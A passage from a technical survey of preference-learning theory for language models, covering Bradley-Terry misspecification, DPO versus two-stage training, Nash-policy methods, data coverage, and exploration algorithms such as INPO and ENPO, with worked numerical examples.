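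The leftover divergence measures how badly Bradley-Terry fails. In the 80 percent cycle, where the fit predicts three ties, the divergence is 0.19 per comparison if the pairs are equally common. In the earlier example with a clear order and three probabilities of 90 percent, it is only 0.024. The divergence is also the extra log loss that remains however many labels Bradley-Terry is trained on. A developer could estimate it by measuring how much lower a more flexible preference model's log loss is on fresh labels.

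Pukdee and colleagues also identify a way of collecting data that makes Bradley-Terry exactly right, which is to draw the winner from one distribution, p₊, and the loser independently from another, p₋. The reward is then log(p₊(y | x)/p₋(y | x)). A synthetic dataset fits this description if it pairs a strong model's responses with a weak model's and always labels the strong model's as better. If the strong model answers A 60 percent and B 40 percent of the time, and the weak model answers A 20 percent and B 80 percent, then A wins six out of seven comparisons with B. The reward class can now contain the true reward, but that reward measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to give a response, which may have little to do with what people prefer.

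### Error terms for an imperfect class

Bounds that hold without realizability are called agnostic. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) derive agnostic bounds on ranking error, the share of comparisons in which a model's scores put the two responses in the wrong order. They show that a model with nearly the lowest training loss in its class also has nearly the lowest ranking error, after corrections they call minimizability gaps.

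The gap for a given loss is the lowest average loss that any single reward function in the class can reach, minus the lowest average loss possible when a different function from the class can be chosen for each pair. In the 80 percent cycle, the best single reward gives a log loss of 0.69, while choosing separately for each pair gives 0.50. The gap is 0.19, equal to the divergence above. For ranking error, the best single reward gives 40 percent and choosing separately gives 20 percent. Mohri and Zhong prove that the gap for log loss is zero if the labels follow Bradley-Terry and the class contains the true reward.

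The converse is false. The gap measures conflict between pairs, so with data on only one pair it is zero, however badly the class fits that pair. Mohri and Zhong use this in their main negative result. Suppose two responses are near-synonyms, people always prefer the first, and no function in the class can separate their scores by more than 0.01. A constant reward then has a log loss within 0.005 of the lowest in the class. But if ties count as errors, it gets every comparison wrong, while the best reward gets every comparison right. They conclude that for classes with such pairs, which they argue include neural networks, no bound of this form can guarantee a ranking error below 100 percent. This is a worst case, and confusing two near-synonyms usually does little harm.

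They propose a modified loss that trains the winner's score to exceed the loser's by a margin γ. This gives a usable bound, but the bound has an extra term, the margin approximation gap, which reflects how far the class falls short of the margin. If scores can differ by at most 2 and the margin is 4, this term is at least 0.53 for the logistic loss, so the bound allows more than 50 percentage points of avoidable error.

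They show that the term vanishes when the class can rank every pair correctly and can scale its scores up without limit. This requires noiseless labels. If 20 percent of the labels on every pair go against the majority, the convexity of the loss makes the term at least 0.2 for every margin. The bound then permits a ranking error of 40 percent where 20 percent is achievable, even if the class contains the true reward. So agnostic bounds exist for reward models, but they are weak when people disagree on the labels.

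### Whether two-stage training or DPO loses more

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) compare the two methods in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, assuming unlimited Bradley-Terry data and exact optimization. They score each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the optimal policy | Both methods find it | DPO finds it, two-stage training may not |
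| Policy class does not | Two-stage training finds the best policy in the class, DPO may not | Either can win |

One of their constructions covers both cases in which only one class fails. The three responses have rewards 1, 1 and 0, the reference policy is uniform and also generates the pairs, and β = 0.1. The first case restricts the policies to the same one-parameter class as before. Raising response 1 above response 3 lowers response 2 below response 3 by the same amount, so DPO stays at the uniform policy, with an average reward of 2/3. Two-stage training learns the true reward and then gives the same good response almost every time, so its average reward is nearly 1.

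If every policy is now allowed but the reward model is restricted to values of the form t, −t and 0, the fitted reward is constant. Two-stage training therefore returns the reference policy, which averages 2/3. DPO has no reward model to restrict, so it divides its answers between the two good responses and averages nearly 1.

New data does not always help DPO when the problem is the policy class. Shi and colleagues give a case in which online DPO, which labels new responses during training, ends at the same policy as ordinary DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to make online DPO's loss approximate the true objective.

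The two methods return the same policy when the reward class is exactly the set of implicit rewards that the policy class can express. Both then minimize the same loss over the same class, so they find the same reward, even if it is wrong, and return the policy that is optimal for it. In the example of Gopalan and colleagues, two-stage training would also average 1.87 if its reward model were restricted to t, −t and 0. It does better in the original example because its reward model is assumed to be accurate.

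Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, had already proved an equivalence of this kind for any finite dataset. In their version, the matching reward for a policy π is log π(y | x), which includes no reference policy, and the result requires no realizability. When they add a reference policy, they assume that the policy class contains the policy DPO would choose if every policy were allowed. Shi and colleagues avoid this assumption because their definition of matching classes already includes the reference policy.

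The equivalence does not seem to hold in practice. In the same paper, Swamy and colleagues trained reward models and policies for summarization from the same starting network, on the same data and with the same optimizer. Policies trained further on their own outputs, ranked by the reward model, still beat ordinary DPO. The researchers favor the explanation that a good reward for summaries is simpler than a good policy, and that networks learn simpler functions from fewer labels even when the class is nominally the same. As evidence, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

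Shi and colleagues argue that policies should be harder to represent than reward models. A reward model scores a finished response, whereas a policy must choose the first word based on how good the reference policy's possible continuations would be. The optimal policy therefore depends on both the reward and the reference policy's behaviour at every step. If they are right, a policy class is more likely to exclude the optimal policy than a reward class of similar size is to exclude the true reward, which favours two-stage training.

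They also prove that reward learning has a statistical advantage over DPO when both classes contain the truth. In a task with two-token responses, where the first token's reward depends on only k of d features, a reward estimator that uses this sparsity has error of order k log d/n, while DPO's is at least of order d/n. But that estimator requires searching over subsets of features. The bound for its computationally efficient substitute, √(k log d/n), is larger than d/n whenever there are enough data for DPO's lower bound to apply, so the proof doesn't establish an advantage for the efficient estimator.

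Their experiments used a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model. Two-stage training did better than online DPO when they froze half the policy's layers. Online DPO did better when they trained only the reward model's last block and output layer. In the first experiment, though, the reward model was the same network that labelled the data, so the result confirms the theorem under ideal conditions but doesn't show how often a learned reward is good enough.

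### A small error in every round

There are fewer results for general preferences. The theorems in the previous two sections have no term for a preference function outside the preference class or an update outside the policy class.

A preference class that excludes P* does little harm if the fitted function is close to P* everywhere. If the fitted function is within ε of P* on every pair, its Nash policy wins at least 1/2 − ε of the time against every opponent under P*, so the duality gap without a KL penalty is at most 2ε. For example, suppose the class is the first section's eight functions and P* is the cycle in which A beats B only 70 percent of the time. The fit is wrong by 0.1 on one pair, its Nash policy is uniform, and the gap under P* is 0.067. But maximum likelihood controls only the average error on logged pairs.

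An iterative method can make a new error in every round. Take the per-round bound for Nash-MD from the last section, and suppose that replacing each exact update with a policy from the class adds at most e to the KL divergence from the Nash policy. After many rounds, the bound settles at

2η/β + e/(ηβ).

Each error fades as later rounds shrink the divergence, but a smaller step size makes it fade more slowly. If e stays fixed, smaller steps reduce the first term and increase the second. With β = 0.1 and the best possible η, reducing the bound to 0.01 requires an e of about one ten-millionth. If e shrinks in proportion to η, so that e = cη, the bound still includes c/β, however small the steps are.

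Repeated fitting within the one-parameter class can lead towards a policy that usually loses to another response, even though the class contains the Nash policy. Take the 80 percent cycle, in which A beats B, with η = 1 and no KL penalty, and start from a policy that answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.143, 0.571 and 0.286. As in the last section, the best fit within the class moves one response's probability in the wrong direction, in this case A's. If we repeat the fit with unlimited labels each time, B's probability reaches 83 percent after 20 rounds and 95 percent after 28. The policy is approaching "always B", which loses to A four times in five.

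If we swap the starting probabilities of A and B, the same procedure moves slowly towards the Nash policy instead. A KL weight above about 0.076, with a uniform reference policy, brings the run back from any starting point. The outcome therefore depends on the size of the error in one round, whether the errors keep pushing in the same direction, and whether the KL penalty is strong enough to counter them.

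### Competing only with the class

Another approach is to look for a policy that no policy in a given class beats, rather than the best policy of all. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) studies a learner that sees a context, such as a search query, picks two of K possible actions, and observes which one wins. The learner has a finite class Π of policies, each of which assigns an action to every context. Its goal is to find a von Neumann winner within Π, which is a random mixture of the policies in Π that wins at least half the time, on average, against each of them.

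Such a mixture exists for any general preferences, by the same minimax argument as for the Nash policy. The guarantee doesn't rely on a preference class, which could be wrong, or assume that updates stay in the policy class. However, it covers only comparisons with policies in Π. If Π contains only "always A" and "always B" in the 80 percent cycle, the winner is "always A", even though "always C" would beat it 80 percent of the time.

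The learner can do without a model of preferences because it estimates the results between policies directly. It compares two actions chosen uniformly at random and scores the outcome as +1 or −1. It then records K² times this score for that pair and zero for every other pair. Each record is very noisy but correct on average, so averaging over contexts gives an unbiased estimate of how any policy in Π fares against any other. With a number of labels of the order of

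K² log(|Π|/δ)/ε²,

all these estimates are accurate at once. The mixture that solves the estimated game then wins at least 1/2 − ε/2 of the time against every policy in Π.

Solving that game is the computationally demanding part. Dudík and colleagues' simplest algorithm runs two copies of a standard bandit algorithm against each other. Its regret over T rounds is of order √(KT log(|Π|/δ)), even if an adversary chooses the contexts and preferences, but it must store a weight for every policy in Π. Two other algorithms avoid storing these weights by assuming a classification oracle, a subroutine that returns the policy in Π with the lowest total loss on a dataset. In effect, each call trains a classifier to optimality. One algorithm needs on the order of K⁶ log(|Π|/δ)/ε⁴ calls, and the other needs K⁸/ε⁴. With ten actions and ε = 0.1, the second figure is a trillion, ignoring constants.

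The regret of both algorithms also grows faster, as T^(2/3), and the final mixture may contain as many policies as there were calls. The method's requirements grow this fast in K, so it could at most choose among a few candidate responses from a language model, and even that looks impractical.

One of the oracle algorithms does have a bound with an error term for every round. It takes a gradient step that usually leaves the set of mixtures, then approximately projects the result back. The final error has one part that shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds and another that is proportional to the inaccuracy of the projections and does not grow with the number of rounds.

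Leaving the set of mixtures does no lasting harm here. The set is convex and contains the target, so projecting the policy back onto it never moves the policy further from the target. The one-parameter class in the example above is not convex, so projecting onto it could move the policy away from the Nash policy. The set of policies a single neural network can represent is not generally convex either.

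## How well logged data must cover the alternatives

Even when the preference class contains P*, a developer with a fixed set of labelled comparisons can end up far from a Nash policy, however large the set is. With a scalar reward, χPO does about as well as a good policy as long as the data cover that policy, but with general preferences the data must also cover the opponents that could beat it.

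### The missing opponent

Huang and colleagues prove this with one prompt, four responses (A, B, C and D) and a preference class of only two functions, P₁ and P₂. Under both functions, A, B and C all tie with one another. The functions differ only on comparisons with D.

| | Chance of beating D under P₁ | Chance of beating D under P₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0% |
| B | 0% | 50% |
| C | 100% | 0% |

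"Always A" is a Nash policy under P₁ because nothing beats A, and "always B" is one under P₂ because nothing beats B. Suppose the data comes from a reference policy that gives A and B half the time each. Both Nash policies then have a coverage coefficient of 2, which is close to the minimum of 1. But the labels only compare A with B, and each label is a coin flip under either function, so even a million of them would not help determine whether P₁ or P₂ is true.

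If the learner answers A and B equally often, D beats it in 75 percent of comparisons whichever function is true. If it instead answers B half the time and C and D a quarter of the time each, the best opponent wins only 62.5 percent. No policy can guarantee a better result. With payoffs from −1 to 1, the duality gap of a policy π is at least π(B) − π(C) + π(D) under P₁ and equals 2π(A) + 2π(C) under P₂. These expressions sum to 1 + π(A), so the gap is at least 1/2 under one of the functions. The theorem of Huang and colleagues gives a smaller lower bound, 1/8, for any algorithm and any number of labels.

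Under Bradley-Terry this couldn't happen. If A and B tied, they would have equal rewards, so they would do equally well against D, and it wouldn't matter which one the learner chose. D might still be better than both, and χPO might miss it, but its guarantee only concerns policies that the data cover. Whether a policy is Nash depends on how it does against every opponent, including those that never appear in the data.

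Coverage still matters when preferences come from a reward. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that, under the Bradley-Terry model, any method restricted to n labelled pairs from the initial policy has a worst-case error of order C/n in KL divergence for large n, where C is a coverage coefficient. The error does go to zero as n grows.

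### Covering every deviation

The four-response example violates a condition from Cui and Du (2022), *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* The condition is that the data cover every pair of policies in which at least one player uses its Nash policy. Cui and Du call this unilateral concentration because only one player deviates at a time. They prove that it is enough for learning a Nash policy, and that leaving out a single deviation can make learning impossible.

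In their example each player has two moves, and the data contain three of the four combinations. The missing payoff is either 0 or 1. If it is 0, both players should use their first move, and if it is 1, both should use their second. Any answer leaves a gap of at least 0.25 in one of the two cases. Huang and colleagues could not reuse this example, because in a preference game both players choose from the same responses and swapping the players must flip the sign of the payoff.

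Unilateral coverage can require fewer pairs than full coverage. If there are 500 responses and the Nash policy always gives the same one, the data need only compare that response with the other 499, not cover all 124,750 pairs. But nobody knows which 499 pairs are needed until the game is solved. And if the Nash policy gives every response some of the time, as in the three-response cycle, the data must contain every pair.

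For pairs that the reference policy generates, Huang and colleagues define the unilateral coverage coefficient as

C_uni = max of π(y | x) π_Nash(y′ | x) / (π_ref(y | x) π_ref(y′ | x)),

where the maximum is over prompts, pairs of responses and all policies π in the policy class. The reference policy draws its two responses independently, so the ratio is a product. One factor says how much more often the opponent gives y than the reference policy does, and the other says the same about the Nash policy and y′.

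Suppose the reference policy in the four-response example gives A and B 49 percent of the time each, and C and D one percent each. If P₁ is true and the opponent may be "always D", the coefficient for "always A" is 1/0.49 × 1/0.01, or about 204. Learning is now possible because about one pair in 50 compares D with A or B. With 500 labels, there are about ten such comparisons, which is usually enough to tell whether P₁ or P₂ is true.

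For a language model, this coefficient can be very large. If the policy class includes an opponent that always gives a response that the reference policy produces once in a billion draws, C_uni is at least a billion. Any useful guarantee has to give such opponents less weight.

### Iterative χPO

Huang and colleagues do this with an iterative version of χPO. It uses payoffs ℓ(y, y′) = 2P(y ≻ y′) − 1, which range from −1 to 1, and has five steps.

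1. Fit the preference function by least squares. Among the candidates, choose the ℓ̂ for which (ℓ(winner, loser) − 1)² has the smallest sum over the n labelled pairs. If A beats B 80 percent of the time, the best value for that pair is 0.6, which is the true payoff. This step assumes that the preference class contains P*. The average squared error on pairs like those in the data is then of order log(|𝒫|/δ)/n.
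2. Draw m more pairs of responses from the reference policy. They need no labels, because ℓ̂ will judge them.
3. Define a reward for the round. Sample a response b from the current policy and give each response y the reward ℓ̂(y, b). On average, this is y's estimated win rate against the current policy, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. This step makes no new assumption.
4. Fit the next policy by regression on the m pairs, so that the change from the current policy predicts the difference between the two responses' rewards. This step assumes mirror-descent realizability in its demanding form, for every function in the preference class. It also assumes that the predictions never exceed some limit V_max in size.
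5. After T rounds, return a policy that picks one of the T policies at random and answers with it. As with SPO, the low regret of the whole sequence makes this mixture hard to beat.

The exact update replaces the logarithm with χPO's link function, so no response's probability exceeds about 1 + 1/β times its reference probability.

The bound on the duality gap of the final policy π̂ is

DG(π̂) ≲ min over C ≥ 1 of {u(C) + C · (V_max log(|Π|/δ)/√m + log(|Π||𝒫|/δ)/√n)}.

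Here u(C), the advantage of uncovered opponents, is how much better the best opponent overall does against π̂ than the best opponent whose χ² divergence from the reference policy is at most C on every prompt. A larger C includes more opponents, so u(C) falls, but the statistical error is multiplied by C.

Suppose the expression in the large brackets is 0.001. The strongest opponent has a payoff of 0.30 against the learned policy and a divergence of 100, while a more ordinary opponent has a payoff of 0.28 and a divergence of 5. The bound is 0.1 with C = 100, but only 0.02 + 0.005 = 0.025 with C = 5. The learner doesn't have to choose C, because the bound holds for all values at once. A rare opponent therefore raises the bound only slightly if a common one is nearly as strong.

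The bound is uninformative when a policy loses only to responses that the reference policy rarely gives. In the original four-response example, only D beats an even mixture of A and B, and the reference policy never gives D. So u(C) is 1/2 for that mixture whatever C is, as we would expect from the impossibility theorem.

If the unilateral coverage coefficient C_uni is finite, one can replace C with C_uni and drop u(C). Huang and colleagues write that the number of labels needed for a gap of ε then grows as C/ε², but their bound implies C²/ε², so ten times worse coverage requires a hundred times as many labels. The logarithm of the class size is also outside the square root, unlike in the bound for χPO with a reward. This is probably an artefact of choosing β without accounting for the class size.

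V_max affects only the term with m, and extra unlabelled pairs are easy to obtain. The number of rounds is a bigger obstacle. The theorem sets T = mn/(nV_max² + m) and β = 1/√T, so with enough unlabelled pairs, T is close to n. With 10,000 labels, the method would need nearly 10,000 rounds with β around 0.01, fitting a new policy in each round. Each step is easy to compute, but anyone using the method is unlikely to run that many rounds.

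### The price of errors about pairs

One can also study coverage without training a policy. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, leave the language model unchanged and improve its answers when a prompt arrives. Their Best-of-Nash method samples N responses from the model, compares every pair using a fitted preference model, solves the resulting N-by-N game exactly, and draws its answer from the game's Nash policy.

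The guarantee depends on ε, the root-mean-square error of the preference model on pairs of responses from the base model, and on the universal coverage, the largest coverage coefficient that any policy could have. Universal coverage equals one divided by the probability of the base model's rarest response. It differs from unilateral coverage, although Hosseini and colleagues also write it as C_uni. With enough samples, the duality gap is at most three times the product of ε and universal coverage. Hosseini and colleagues also construct cases in which no method can guarantee a gap below about a third of that product, so the product is the best achievable guarantee up to a constant factor.

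For the same problem with a scalar reward, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* had shown that the smallest achievable shortfall is the reward model's error times the square root of the comparison policy's coverage coefficient. If the error is 0.01 and the coverage coefficient is 100 in both cases, then, ignoring constants, the shortfall with a reward is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. The gap with general preferences is 0.01 × 100 = 1, which is the largest possible gap, so the bound guarantees nothing.

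The difference arises because a small average error allows a larger error on a single pair than on a single response. Suppose the base model gives 100 responses equally often. A reward model that is wrong by 0.1 about one response and right about the other 99 has a root-mean-square error of 0.01. A preference model can have the same root-mean-square error while being wrong by 0.71 about one pair, because that pair is drawn only once in 5,000 draws on average. An error of 0.71 is easily enough to make a response that clearly loses the comparison look like the clear winner.

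The lower bound uses such a pair. In the preference model, response 1 narrowly beats every other response, and all the others tie. In one possible world, response 1 beats response 2 by a wider margin than in the model, and in the other it narrowly loses to response 2. The learner can't distinguish the two worlds, so its best option is to give response 1 half the time.

This construction works only for errors up to √2/(3K), where K is the number of equally likely responses. For K = 100 the limit is 0.0047, and the unavoidable gap at that error is 1/6. The figure of 1 in the comparison above is therefore an extrapolation. Still, knowing only that a preference model's error is at most 0.01 doesn't rule out a gap of 1/6.

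The construction also uses a uniform base model, so every response has the same coverage coefficient. It therefore can't show that universal coverage is the right measure, though it does show that the gap grows in proportion to coverage rather than to its square root. The impossibility theorem is better evidence that covering the Nash policy alone is not enough.

In the experiments, Best-of-Nash did well with only 64 samples per prompt. With another language model as the judge, its win rate against reference answers was 73.5 percent on the summarization dataset TL;DR, compared with 62.9 percent for the base model, and 48.8 percent on UltraFeedback, compared with 23.9 percent. The theorem requires far more samples, about 2,100 responses and 2.2 million comparisons for a single prompt when the error is 0.01 and the coverage is 100. With an error of 0.1, 64 samples are enough only if every response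 has a probability of at least about 19 percent, which is hardly ever true of a language model.

So the method works well outside the conditions of its theorem. But a win rate against a fixed set of answers is a much easier test than a duality gap, which is measured against the best possible opponent.

### Why a KL penalty changes the answer

Wu and colleagues seem to prove what Huang and colleagues prove impossible. Their offline method fits a preference function by maximum likelihood and returns its exact Nash policy in the game with a KL penalty. It makes no allowance for uncertainty, and Ye and colleagues had warned against this very procedure because it exploits errors in the fitted function. Wu and colleagues nevertheless prove that the result is within ε of the Nash value once the number of labels reaches

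(8/β) · (e^(2/β) + (4/β²) e^(8/β)) · C_ref · log(|𝒫|/δ)/ε.

They describe this as requiring only single-policy coverage, the kind of guarantee that the impossibility theorem rules out, but the data must cover the reference policy, not the Nash policy. C_ref measures how well the data cover pairs in which both responses come from the reference policy. If the reference policy generated the data, C_ref is 1 and the condition holds automatically.

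The two theorems don't conflict, because they concern different games. Huang and colleagues want a policy that no other policy beats in plain win rate. In the game of Wu and colleagues, both players are penalized for their KL divergence from the reference policy. If the reference policy never gives D, the penalty for using D is infinite, so neither player uses it. Only A and B remain, and they tie, so the Nash policy is the reference policy itself, even though D beats it 75 percent of the time in plain win rate. The learner finds this policy without any labels.

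Now let the reference policy produce D once in a thousand responses, and otherwise A and B equally often. A hundred labelled pairs will then probably not include D. Suppose a learner who knows nothing about D returns the reference policy. The next table gives the most that an opponent can gain against that policy, beyond an even result and after subtracting the penalty. The figures are the same under P₁ and P₂.

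| KL weight β | Best opponent's gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003 |
| 0.1 | 0.0009 |
| 0.01 | 0.18 |
| No penalty | 0.25 |

The penalty limits both the Nash policy and the opponent to at most e^(1/β) times the reference probability of any response. With β = 1, an opponent can therefore give D at most 2.7 times in a thousand, and the learner loses almost nothing by not knowing about D. With β = 0.01, the best opponent gives D practically every time, and the learner does almost as badly as with no penalty, so it needs enough labels to learn about D.

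This is why Wu and colleagues' bound contains exponentials in 1/β. The factor in front of C_ref is about 95,000 for β = 1 and about 2 × 10^39 for β = 0.1. Ye and colleagues warned about optimizing hard against a fitted function, which means using a small β, where this guarantee is useless. Wu and colleagues say further study is needed to determine whether the exponential factors are necessary. They tested the online version of their method in simulations with six responses and β = 1, an easy case because the penalty is strong. Its regret was slightly higher than that of methods that explore deliberately.

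Making β very small brings the penalized game close to the plain one, but it is not a practical way around the impossibility theorem. In plain win rate, the penalized Nash policy falls below 50 percent against any opponent by at most β times the opponent's KL divergence from the reference policy. For "always D" in the last example, the divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9. To guarantee at least 45 percent against D, β has to be about 0.007, and the factor in the number of labels then exceeds 10^480. If the reference policy never gives D, the divergence is infinite and no positive β gives any guarantee.

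Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, analyse almost the same method, with least squares in place of maximum likelihood, and avoid the exponential. For payoffs from −1 to 1, they bound the duality gap of the penalized game by a constant times

(1/β + 1/β³) · C_uni · log(|𝒫|/δ)/n.

With β = 0.1, the factor that depends on β is 1,010 instead of 10^39, but this result assumes unilateral coverage. Its coefficient compares how much two candidate functions can disagree about a pair with their average disagreement on the data. In the example where D appears once in a thousand responses, the coefficient is about 500, since only one pair in 500 can be used to distinguish P₁ from P₂.

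The proof shows why only unilateral coverage matters. Errors in the fitted function can move the Nash policy. But swapping the players flips the sign of the payoff, and this symmetry cancels the errors on pairs in which both players have left the Nash policy. Only the errors on pairs where one player still uses the Nash policy remain, and the policy moves by at most 2/β times the largest of these.

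The penalty also makes the value of the game curve around the Nash policy, so the loss is proportional to the square of the policy's distance from it. The squared error of a least-squares fit to n labels shrinks as 1/n, so the gap does too. Halving the gap therefore takes twice as many labels, compared with four times as many under the bounds of Ye and colleagues and of iterative χPO. Replacing the exact Nash policy with T rounds of self-play adds an error of order 1/(β√T). *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the 1/n rate to games with several successive moves, again under unilateral coverage.

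Neither guarantee is always better. If β = 1 and some responses have a probability of one in a trillion, the factor of 95,000 is probably much better than relying on unilateral coverage. If β = 0.1 and the candidates disagree mostly about common responses, the bound of Zhang, Chen and Jiang is far better. For language models, β is usually small and almost every response is extremely rare, so a moderate coefficient is possible only if the preference class links rare responses to common ones. The bilinear model of Lee and colleagues does this through its features, because two candidates that agree on a varied enough set of common responses must also agree on the rare ones. The reach of an offline guarantee then depends on whether the features describe the rare responses correctly, and the logged comparisons provide little evidence about that.

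## Why online methods must also explore

Collecting new comparisons during training can fill gaps in logged data, but it can still miss responses that the policy rarely produces. INPO collects comparisons in every round by sampling both responses from the current policy and requesting a label. The first policy is the reference policy, so if the reference policy gives a response once in a billion draws, the first round will almost certainly miss it. Labels for other responses may not lead the learner to sample it later.

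A small KL weight makes this worse, because it lets the Nash policy rely on responses that the reference policy practically never gives.

### An example where INPO learns nothing

Nan and colleagues prove that INPO can get stuck in this way even when its policy class satisfies mirror-descent realizability. Their example has one prompt and three responses, A, B and C. A always beats B, B always beats C, and A and C tie. The reference policy produces A and C with probability e^(−1/(4β)) each, and B otherwise. With β = 0.01, A and C each come up about once in 72 billion draws.

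| | Chance of beating A | Chance of beating B | Chance of beating C | Reference policy | Nash policy, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 100% | 50% | 1 in 72 billion | 78% |
| B | 0% | 50% | 100% | almost 100% | 1.3% |
| C | 50% | 0% | 50% | 1 in 72 billion | 21% |

The Nash policy favours A because A's advantage over B outweighs the penalty for using such a rare response. It also gives C fairly often, because C ties with A and loses only to B, which the Nash policy seldom gives.

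INPO starts from the reference policy, so nearly every pair it draws is two copies of B. Its regression compares the change in log-probability for the winner with the change for the loser. When both are B, the difference is zero for every candidate policy, so the loss is the same for all of them and the label provides no information. INPO can therefore choose the reference policy again for the next round, and the same thing happens.

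With n labelled pairs per round, Nan and colleagues show that INPO can remain at the reference policy through round T with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

4n(T + 1) ≤ δ e^(1/(4β)).

For δ = 0.1, about 6,700 labelled pairs are therefore too few when β = 0.02, and about 1.8 billion are too few when β = 0.01. The duality gap stays at about 0.5 for any small β if the opponent may use any policy, because the best opponent answers A and scores about 0.75 after its penalty. The proof gives a weaker lower bound of 2β KL(π_ref ‖ π_Nash), which is about 0.087 for β = 0.01 and decreases as β decreases.

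Misspecification does not cause this failure. The policy class is built, as described earlier, from the reference policy's exact updates and the Nash policy. For β = 0.01, it has about 270,000 policies, many of which give A most of the time.

The proof assumes that the learner keeps its current policy when all policies fit equally well. This seems realistic because gradient descent starts from the current policy and a constant loss has no gradient. A learner that broke ties at random might find a better policy. The exponential comes from making A rarer as β falls. If the reference policy produced A one percent of the time, INPO would soon sample it at any β.

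### Optimism when there is a reward

Exploratory preference optimization (XPO), which Xie, Foster and colleagues proposed in 2025, addresses the same problem under the Bradley-Terry model. As Nan and colleagues describe it, each round compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. XPO then minimizes the DPO loss plus a small multiple of the sum of log π(y′) over the reference policy's responses y′. The extra term favours policies that give those responses less often.

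The formula for the optimal policy explains why this is a sensible way to explore. If π is optimal for a reward r, the average of β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the reference policy's responses equals the reference policy's average reward minus β log Z, where β log Z is the penalized score of π. Minimizing this average therefore favours rewards under which the optimal policy scores much higher than the reference policy. This makes XPO optimistic when the labels do not determine the reward. For example, if every comparison so far is between B and B, the DPO loss is constant, and the extra term selects the policy that gives B least often, so the next round tries other responses.

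This argument relies on a scalar reward and a single score to maximize, and general preferences provide neither. A response's win rate depends on the opponent. The duality gap depends on the best opponent, which may use responses the learner has never sampled. Optimism about the learner's own responses can also waste labels on comparisons that don't affect the Nash policy.

### How ENPO explores

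Nan and colleagues propose exploratory Nash preference optimization (ENPO), which keeps INPO's policy updates but chooses some of its samples deliberately. Round t has four steps.

1. **Collect pairs.** Draw t pairs, each with one response from the policy before the current one and one from an explorer policy chosen in the last round. Add them to the pairs from all earlier rounds.
2. **Estimate win rates.** For every response in the stored pairs, draw t opponents from the current policy and ask for a label on each comparison. The share of wins is the estimated win rate.
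3. **Update the policy.** Fit the mirror-descent equation by least squares on the stored pairs, using the estimated win rates. At the same time, reward the new policy for giving high probability to t fresh responses from the current policy.
4. **Choose the next explorer.** Look for a policy whose responses would reveal a disagreement that the stored pairs leave open.

The extra term in the third step has the opposite sign to XPO's. The average of −log π over the current policy's responses equals, up to a constant, the KL divergence from the current policy to π, so the term keeps each policy close to the previous one.

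For the fourth step, let π_t be the new policy and π a rival from the policy class, and write D(y) = log(π_t(y)/π(y)). ENPO picks the explorer and the rival together to maximize

(average of D over the current policy − average of D over the explorer)² / (λ + sum over past rounds of the average of (D(y) − D(y′))²).

The denominator is small when the rival and the new policy agree on the stored pairs, and the numerator is large when they disagree about the explorer's responses. In the three-response example, every rival agrees with the new policy on pairs where both responses are B, so the denominator equals λ for all of them. ENPO can then choose an explorer that gives A most of the time. The next round's pairs contain A, and the win-rate estimates show that A beats the current policy almost every time.

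The proof compares the fitted policy with the exact update. The term that keeps policies close together controls the error on the current policy's own responses. The explorer is needed to control the rest of the error, which is on responses that some opponent might give. Because the explorer maximizes the ratio above, no opponent's responses can reveal a much larger error than the explorer's do. The next regression then includes the explorer's pairs.

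The argument uses mirror-descent realizability twice. The regression's candidates must include the exact update, so that the fitted policy's loss is no higher than the exact update's. The candidates for the rival must also include it, because otherwise the search could miss the error that matters.

### What the ENPO guarantee costs

For small β and a step size of about 2β, the regret over T rounds is at most of the order of

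√(S T) · log(T|Π|/δ)/β²,

where regret is the total gain of the best fixed opponent against the learner's policies. This hides a constant V, which appears in the assumption that the log-probabilities of any two policies in the class differ by at most V/β. The guarantee applies to the best of the learner's policies or to their uniform mixture. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies this bound by about 100, apart from changes in S and the logarithm.

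The coefficient S limits how often new disagreements can appear. Nan and colleagues bound it by a logarithm of T times the coverage coefficient of the best possible distribution over pairs. In the example, a uniform distribution over the nine ordered pairs has a coverage coefficient of at most 9, whereas covering A with the reference policy's samples gives a coefficient in the tens of billions. The learner does not need to know the best distribution. But if, for each of K responses, a policy class contains a policy that always gives that response, even the best distribution has a coefficient of K². For language models, S is therefore moderate only if the policies in the class share most of their likely responses.

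ENPO also needs many labels, about 26 million for a hundred rounds. In round t, the learner compares each of t(t + 1) stored responses with t opponents, and it must repeat all the estimates whenever the current policy changes. Because the average regret shrinks like 1/√T while the total number of labels grows like T⁴, halving the average regret takes about four times as many rounds and 256 times as many labels. The methods that fit a preference function, such as the online algorithm of Ye and colleagues, need only about four times as many labels to halve it. Nan and colleagues say they did not optimize the batch size.

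The constants are large too. In the three-response example with β = 0.01, the bound rules out a policy as weak as the reference policy only after about 10^18 rounds, even if S takes its smallest value, 1. ENPO's guarantee requires fewer labels than INPO's lower bound in this example only when β falls to about 0.001. The theorem shows that exploration can replace exponential growth in 1/β with polynomial growth, but it doesn't give a realistic estimate of how many labels are needed.

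The computation is also difficult. ENPO avoids a Nash oracle and never fits a preference function, but the theorem assumes that the learner solves the regression exactly and finds the best combination of explorer and rival in the whole policy class. With a finite class, the learner could try all |Π|² combinations. With a neural network, the search is a difficult optimization problem over two sets of parameters, and the version that Nan and colleagues run on language models uses a substitute that takes less computation.

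### Logarithmic regret from a preference class

Bonus-Explorer ENPO (BENPO), a second algorithm from Nan and colleagues, makes different assumptions. Its preference class is finite and contains P*, and its policy class includes every policy that can produce the same responses as the reference policy. BENPO therefore doesn't need to assume mirror-descent realizability.

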